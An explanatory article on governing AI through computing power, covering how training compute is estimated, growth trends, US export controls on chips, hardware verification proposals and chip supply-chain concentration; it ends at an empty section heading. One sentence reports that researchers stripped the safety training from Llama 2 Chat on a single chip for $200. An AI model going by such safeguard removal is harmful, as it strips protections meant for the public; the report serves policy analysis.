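# Governing AI through computing power: chips, compute thresholds and hardware mechanisms

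## Computing power and how it is measured

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power. A government may track who has large amounts of computing power, widen or restrict access to it, or require limits built into the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, lists these uses. It summarizes a longer paper by nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry.

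People in the field call computing power "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Compute is the physical input, consisting of chips that are made by a handful of companies and housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Governing AI through compute requires measuring it, and there is more than one quantity to measure.

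### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The first and traditionally largest stage is pretraining. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and software slightly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

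Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. A developer trains a given model once, over weeks or months, but inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from its own attempts, because producing those attempts is inference.

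Both kinds of work consist mostly of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of it done in parallel. AI chips are data-center processors that specialize in this. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are rivals. The H100 sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group, and much of what outsiders know about the world's compute comes from its estimates. It estimates that a current AI chip working at full capacity needs roughly a kilowatt of power, about as much as a microwave oven.

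One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, developers mostly keep the chips in one building because the chips must constantly exchange results, and distance slows that exchange.

### A total and a rate

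The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a chip or cluster can do it. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, but the units differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour.

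An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or nearly a quadrillion operations a second, when it works with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Peak speed is a fixed property of the chip, while total FLOP depends on the job, so a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer. Limits on models are therefore naturally set in FLOP, and limits on facilities in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an international agreement could use either unit.

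### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers often don't publish how much compute a model took. Outsiders can estimate it from the model or from the hardware.

The estimate from the model needs two numbers, the count of parameters and the count of training tokens:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

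The estimate from the hardware multiplies what the chips could do by how long they ran, with a correction for the fact that they never reach their peak:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to the model's arithmetic. Much of the rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or for results from other chips.

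Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta was unusually open about it. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used 16,384 H100s. Their combined peak is 16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which falls to about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ at 40% utilization. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5.8 million seconds, or about 68 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s with the same utilization would need three years.

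The hardware method can also be used to estimate the cost of a training run. For the Llama run, 68 days on 16,384 chips comes to roughly 27 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for more recent training runs. At that price, the Llama run would cost about $40 million to $80 million.

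The 68 days are not an independent check on the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP total, because the calculation started from that total and solved for time. Estimating the total from the hardware requires knowing the utilization, which outsiders mostly guess. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 35% the Llama run would take 77 days, and at 15% about six months. If an analyst knows only the number of chips and the number of days, the same range of utilization makes the FLOP estimate uncertain by a factor of more than two.

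Several other things drive the two estimates apart:

- **Extra work.** The first formula covers only the arithmetic that training strictly requires. Real clusters do more. They repeat work after a crash, and they often throw away intermediate results to save memory and then compute them again.
- **Parameters that sit idle.** In many recent models only a fraction of the parameters work on any one token. The formula then needs the active parameters, and an analyst who puts in the full count will overshoot, sometimes by a lot.
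- **Number formats.** Halving the number of bits in the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. An analyst who assumes 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit has the wrong peak speed. (A FLOP total also hides the format, so equal totals can stand for rather different amounts of chip time.)
- **Reinforcement learning.** The factor of 6 fits a token that the network both reads and learns from. It fits badly when the model writes many attempts and learns from only some of them. Utilization drops too: Denain and Wu assume at most about 20% for this stage.

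Close agreement can also be misleading, because engineers commonly calculate utilization by dividing the required arithmetic from the first formula by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak. Using that utilization in the second formula gives the first formula's result again.

### Where the compute goes

The available figures suggest that AI companies spend well under half of their compute on training the models they release.

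OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D share was higher in 2024. Epoch AI draws on press reports that put the 2025 compute bill of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

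The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for the smaller part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared three companies. Their estimate for OpenAI covers 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D compute spending from the companies' IPO filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the published models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
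|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a large, carefully tuned run does, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

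If the 2024 proportion still held in 2025, the OpenAI figures together imply that final training runs took only about a twentieth of the company's compute. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different years, but it would have to be far too low for final training runs to be the main use of OpenAI's chips.

The current split between pretraining and reinforcement learning within a final run is harder to determine. Denain and Wu count both as part of the final run, and none of the spending figures above separates them. The split matters for measurement because utilization is low in reinforcement learning, so a developer that moves chip-hours there from pretraining adds fewer FLOP to the model's total for the same money.

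### How much compute there is

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about half. Because these chips differ in age and performance, analysts convert the count to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million.

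Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can considerably change the measured growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

H100-equivalents measure chips' specifications on paper, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A chip's memory and its links to other chips can matter as much as its arithmetic, especially for inference. When Epoch AI built an index that takes these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore better for estimating how much hardware exists than how much service it can provide.

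The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 added up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches the number of chips only by coincidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total actually running at around 16 million if chips take three months to install, and around 12 million if they take six. Later estimates for the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, most of them with wide error bars. Together that is about 6 million, or a little under 40% of the higher operating total and about half of the lower one. Much of the rest serves smaller developers, openly downloadable models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

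The capacity added to the stock each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The computing power used in individual training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times the Llama run. Newer models may well have used more, but public data on the training of closed models has been scarce since early 2025.

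Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. The two rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures directly for leading chips.

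The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026 and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for about 870,000 average American homes. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since taken the lead. Epoch AI projected in June that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. A cluster of that size could complete the Llama 3.1 training run in about a day if it sustained 40% utilization across all its chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own chips and has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

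## How the idea developed from 2018 to 2026

### Chips as a point of control

In early 2018, most writers on AI and society mentioned computing power only to note that it had become abundant. A 2016 White House report, for example, named more powerful computers in passing as one of three causes of recent progress. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looked instead at who makes the chips and where. Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, judged hardware more centralized than software or data, easier to monitor, and less able to escape regulation. Sastry and colleagues credit him as one of the first to see what this could mean for governance.

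Companies and professional bodies were writing ethical principles for AI, but Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology. Hardware gave governments something more tangible to act on. He mentioned export controls, support for a domestic chip industry, and standards for chip design.

He also warned that this point of control might not last. Researchers would need less compute if they learned to train models on far fewer examples, or to reuse in one field what a model had learned in another. Worries about access to chips could push people to invest in such methods.

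### How fast was compute growing?

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

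Amodei and Hernandez's series starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in 2012 on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. They estimated its training compute once from the network and once from the hardware, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 million times as much.) They expected most of their estimates to be right only within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold increase.

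The growth rate of compute got the attention, but the fact that it could be measured was more useful for governance. Amodei and Hernandez observed that the other two inputs, algorithms and data, are difficult to track. Their policy advice was modest. They recommended starting early on safety and malicious use, and increasing public funding for academic research because some kinds of AI work were becoming expensive.

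Many readers took the trend as a sign that very capable systems were close. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If developers needed 300,000 times more compute to get the progress of those years, progress was expensive and might slow when the money ran out. His post for AI Impacts, a research group, compared this with drug development, where spending had grown exponentially while the pace of new drugs had only held steady. It also cited Ryan Carey's argument that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

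The 3.4-month doubling time did not hold as a long-term trend. Amodei and Hernandez had data on only 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123, going back to the 1950s, and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had fitted one line to two different trends. Around late 2015, a few large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times more compute than everyone else, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. A line that runs from ordinary systems to these much larger ones is too steep.

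Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in this explanation, since their trend for the largest models is based on only 16 models. But their larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period that OpenAI covered, so Amodei and Hernandez seem to have measured an unusual period about right.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a more recent figure for the largest language models. The estimates compare as follows:

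| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 5× |

These differences compound quickly. AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's data, dates from October 2017 and took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the training-compute record had kept doubling every 3.4 months until xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have grown by a factor of more than 100 million, but it grew by a factor of about 1,700.

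In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had correctly argued that the rate OpenAI found could not continue for long. They also predicted that AI progress would have to turn partly away from using ever more compute. That forecast was less accurate, because although algorithms improved a great deal, developers also kept increasing the compute in their largest language models.

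### From research on supply chains to export controls

CSET opened in January 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies. Its researchers turned Hwang's general point about hardware into specific advice for the US government.

Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020) gave the field a lasting term, the "AI triad", for data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, as he acknowledged, but policymakers had not. His Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, also from 2020, argued that Washington gave nearly all its attention to data and algorithms, and that China was doing well in both. It argued that compute, which people treated as a boring commodity, was where one country could put pressure on another.

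In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the technical argument for applying export controls to hardware. They argued that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets, and that a country couldn't simply use worse hardware to get around the controls. They found that specialized AI chips are tens to thousands of times more efficient at AI work than general-purpose processors, and that a thousandfold advantage equals about 26 years of improvement in ordinary processors. Even older AI chips raise costs at least tenfold, mainly because they use so much electricity.

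The remaining question was where in the supply chain to apply pressure. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had picked out photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML made all of the most advanced machines, which cost over $100 million each, and Japan's Nikon was its only competitor in the next most advanced kind. The industry labels chip generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Khan estimated that without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90 nanometers at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 or less. He thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive industry of its own within a decade.

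In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Khan's colleague Carrick Flynn (2020) recommended that the United States restrict exports of chipmaking machines but keep selling chips, apart from narrow controls on particular users and uses. He argued that China would then depend on chips from democratic countries, which could use that dependence as leverage. Broad controls on chips without strict controls on the machines would only push China to make its own chips. As an example, he cited the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a domestic design instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

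Two events in 2020 strengthened the case that compute mattered. Amodei and his colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute. OpenAI then released GPT-3, a language model much larger and better than its predecessors. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls that these events convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration. He, Khan and a few like-minded officials arrived at the White House in 2021 and spent almost two years getting export controls through the government. By his account, people outside government had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, and turning it into policy was slower.

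In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as chips, instead of a lead of a couple of generations, as before (quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China*, 2025). Export controls followed on October 7, stopping Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricting chipmaking equipment. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries, while another observer called it an act of war.

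The government had thus adopted CSET's analysis but not Flynn's advice to keep selling chips. Sastry and colleagues report that some critics still think keeping China dependent would have been wiser. Buchanan, by contrast, wishes he had done more, sooner. He also insists that the policy never relied on predictions of superhuman AI. Officials justified it by citing the use of such chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, which he thinks was reason enough.

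The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It traces the idea of a choke point to Flynn and Khan, and then to a national commission on AI that used the term 14 times in its 2021 report. It argues that Washington built a policy on a concept that nobody had tested or even clearly defined. The timing supports part of this argument. The researchers had offered preliminary assessments and listed possible side effects, including Chinese retaliation, and some of them were carrying out the policy within three years.

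### Checking what developers say

A second line of research also began in 2020, out of concern that AI companies were making promises about safety and privacy that outsiders couldn't check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors examined ways to make such promises verifiable, including through hardware.

They recommended adding security features to AI chips. Many ordinary processors already had a secure enclave, an area whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, which someone far away can check (remote attestation). Together, these features might one day prove that a model had never left a particular chip. The obstacle was cost, because AI chips changed quickly and each new design would need its own security work.

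Brundage and his co-authors also wanted companies to account for their compute precisely and in a standard way. An auditor could then compare the compute that a company owned with the compute it had reported for a project, and ask about the difference. Much later work on verification relies on some version of this comparison. They thought cloud providers could help too, since one provider serves many AI developers and could check on all of them.

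At first, little of this became policy. Interest grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and lawmakers began looking for ways to regulate AI at home. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs against records from the chips. That same year, President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Early in 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips with built-in controls in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Sastry and colleagues then brought export controls, reporting rules and verification into one framework.

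By 2025, more of the research concerned agreements between rivals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware and policy specialists to examine how chips could report the amount of compute in a training run and the cluster's layout and location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate security processor, beside or inside an AI chip, that would check what the chip does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, so that a country trying to cheat would have to get past more than one kind of check.

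Export controls require cooperation only among the countries that supply chips and equipment, but for an agreement between the United States and China, China would also have to trust the technology used for verification. It would be very unlikely to accept a secret American component in every server, which helps explain why the proposal for flexible guarantees includes open-source designs for the security processor. The proposal also includes tests in which the developer keeps its model secret and the inspector keeps the test secret. In 2026, a wider debate about slowing AI development gave such work a more immediate purpose.

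Work on denying chips to China continued. CNAS (2026) warned that selling AI chips to China adds to the computing power its government can use against American interests, and recommended location verification to catch smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss location verification, as a way to support claims about responsible development. The same feature could therefore help enforce either an embargo or a treaty.

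### Four aims and the groups behind them

People who agree that compute is a good place to intervene want quite different things from it. Their aims fall roughly into four groups.

| Aim | What compute is for | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Keeping advanced chips from rivals and supplying allies | CSET, CNAS, IAPS, RAND |
| Domestic safety regulation | Finding the developers that should report, test or need a license | GovAI |
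| International restraint | Checking that countries keep to agreed limits | MIRI, Oxford Martin AIGI, RAND |
| Fair access | Spreading compute beyond a few companies and countries | AI Now Institute, competition scholars |

IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank that has studied chip smuggling and location verification. RAND is a much older and larger research organization with roots in defense. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, became RAND's head in 2022 after working in the White House. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, when they helped write the 2024 framework paper. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research group at the University of Oxford. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much more pessimistic group in California that wants an international halt to the development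 of superintelligent AI.

The sharpest disagreement is over the American lead. The national security group values a lead either in itself or, as Buchanan puts it, because it gives the government time, which it must then use well. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so it matters little which country builds one first. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for a treaty. A treaty that relies on counting chips at a few factories gets harder to verify as more countries build factories.

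GovAI's researchers have mostly worked on rules for an industry that continues to develop more powerful models, such as reporting requirements and licenses for the largest training runs. Such rules would not satisfy MIRI, because a developer could follow them all and still build an AI that no one can control. Critics of regulation object that licenses would protect large companies from competition and let them shape the rules in their favor.

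Analysts also disagree over national security policy. CNAS (2025) wanted the United States to promote its AI infrastructure abroad through partnerships, which is a different task from keeping chips out of China. Some researchers at CSET doubted how much any policy on compute could achieve. In *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, Musser drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that most probably lacked talented colleagues more than chips. This is weaker evidence against controls on the largest models, since most AI researchers don't build those.

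Advocates of fair access object to the concentration that makes compute easy to govern. The AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* (2023) describes key points in the supply chain as monopolized by one or a handful of firms. In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust*, two scholars of competition policy ask regulators to examine mergers and abuses of market power from chip design to cloud services. Governments have mostly responded with subsidies. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all funded public computing for AI research. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government can move faster by paying for researchers to use commercial clouds, but that the money goes to the largest cloud companies and can strengthen their position.

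## The argument that compute is the most governable input

Much of the later work on compute governance starts from an argument that Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024. In outline:

1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of compute.
2. Large amounts of compute are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, more so than the other inputs to AI.
3. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making AI chips.
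4. Governments that act on compute can therefore gain visibility into AI development, influence over who gets to do it, and ways to enforce rules.

Premise 1 is that compute matters, and premises 2 and 3 are that governments could control it. The conclusion leaves open whether they should. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) restated the argument in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. The title makes a stronger claim than the text, where they warn that controls on compute can also prop up the powerful and that "some things are better ungoverned".

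### Why compute matters

The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Sastry and colleagues. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this growth. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, it grows by a factor of roughly 40 to 90 in thirteen years. Developers got the rest by spending more, and they kept spending because larger runs reliably produced better models, as scaling laws predict.

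These laws are much worse at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Premise 1 also applies mainly to general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under a hundredth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. A similarly small model that helped design pathogens would fall below any limit meant for chatbots. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and think compute governance suits risks that come from a few very compute-intensive models. They also accept that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year, but expect the leading models to keep needing the most compute.

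### What makes compute governable

Detectability means that outsiders can find out who has a large amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip cluster at Amazon's cloud business. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site like that requires permits, a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, while writing a new training algorithm requires none of these.

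Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that two users cannot have a chip's full capacity at the same time. Published data and algorithms are neither, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. A thief can also copy a trained model, because it is a file of numbers.

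Compute is quantifiable because people can describe it in agreed units, such as the number of chips, their speed and the capacity of the links between them. Good ideas have no such unit, and measures of talent are poor. Citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favor older researchers.

Sastry and colleagues say that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is truer of hardware than of training runs, because outsiders often have only rough estimates of how much compute a run used. Even hardware counts rely partly on estimates, since companies don't disclose exact sales for most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue figures and other evidence, but its estimates of who owns the chips do not explicitly model the number smuggled into China.

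Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

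These ratings are relative judgments, so compute could be the most governable input and still not be governable enough for a particular purpose.

### Four hard cases

Small clusters are difficult to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings, so the site looks odd from above. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

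The table compares these sizes with a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use, and assumes 40% utilization.

| Cluster | Power | What shows from outside | Time for a GPT-4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 2 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 19 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 16 years |

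A run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years even on the largest of these clusters. Detection therefore works best at the frontier, where premise 1 requires it, and much less well against anyone repeating what the leading companies did some years ago. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, 100,000. Sales records offer a second check. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, 15.7 million can be traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

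A rented cluster raises a different problem, because its location may be known while its users are not. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips. Renting makes exclusion easier, since the cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment. It also makes the company the best source of information, since it must track chip-hours to bill customers and can see how much data flows in and out. Those data flows help distinguish inference from training, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while one that is training usually reads data stored nearby.

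A cloud company can't easily see what a customer is training, and it has commercial reasons not to ask. A government would have to require cloud companies to identify large customers and report their compute use. Such a rule need not affect many people, because renting enough H100s for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $105 million to $210 million, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 40% utilization.

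Gaming chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and anyone can buy one. AlexNet was trained on only two. Gaming chips are hard to find or withhold. Monitoring them would mean monitoring private homes, so Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware. The exemption would cover almost all chips, since data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Gaming chips aren't used for frontier training because linking thousands of them is slow and inefficient. Sastry and colleagues concede that this inefficiency might not deter a motivated developer, and that nothing fundamental rules the method out.

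A stolen model is the hardest case for compute governance. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 16,384 chips, but running one copy of a leading model may take only a few dozen, according to Sastry and colleagues, and smaller models need far fewer. Safety training gives little protection once someone has the model's weights. Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for anyone to download, using a single chip at a cost of $200.

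Sastry and colleagues argue that because nobody can reliably find every copy of a model, rules on how people use it can't be the only protection, and governments need to intervene earlier, while the developer is still training it in a large data center. This reasoning is sound but limited, because a single theft of the model can undo a control applied during training. Compute still limits what the thief can do, since serving millions of users or running huge numbers of copies also takes a large data center.

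### Who makes the chips

An AI chip starts with a design, usually by Nvidia or a large technology company such as Google. A factory then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. For the most advanced chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data quickly enough to keep it busy. The last major step is packaging, which mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

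| Step | Who dominates it |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with about half of all AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, with 73% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Packaging | TSMC, with nearly all capacity of the leading type |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
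| Ownership of the finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% of computing capacity at the end of 2025 |

TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its 73% share, from Counterpoint Research, covers all contract manufacturing, including cheap chips for household appliances. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity in the two advanced generations that matter most for AI, 3 and 5 nanometers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The memory figures are estimates from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* and add up to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI found that the five big owners held 63% at the start of 2024, so this part of the chain has become more concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote.

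A government that wanted to count AI chips would do better to track memory and packaging than wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment account for much of the rest. But the same companies take 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and they used nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

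Supply is also slow to expand, which makes exclusion more effective because a buyer cut off by one supplier has few alternatives. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

Market shares can change quickly. Samsung's share of memory revenue rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter, though the number of companies to watch stayed at three. A new supplier would matter more than a shift in shares. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes TSMC's lead as being challenged, because Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market before TSMC did. Those were not data-center AI chips, but Zeng (2026) reports that Samsung has also won orders for AI accelerators, including one of Nvidia's. China is also trying to build its own supply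 chain.

Concentration in a few companies also doesn't give any one government control. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron and the main chip designers are American. The United States can't use most of these choke points unless its allies agree or it pressures them.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

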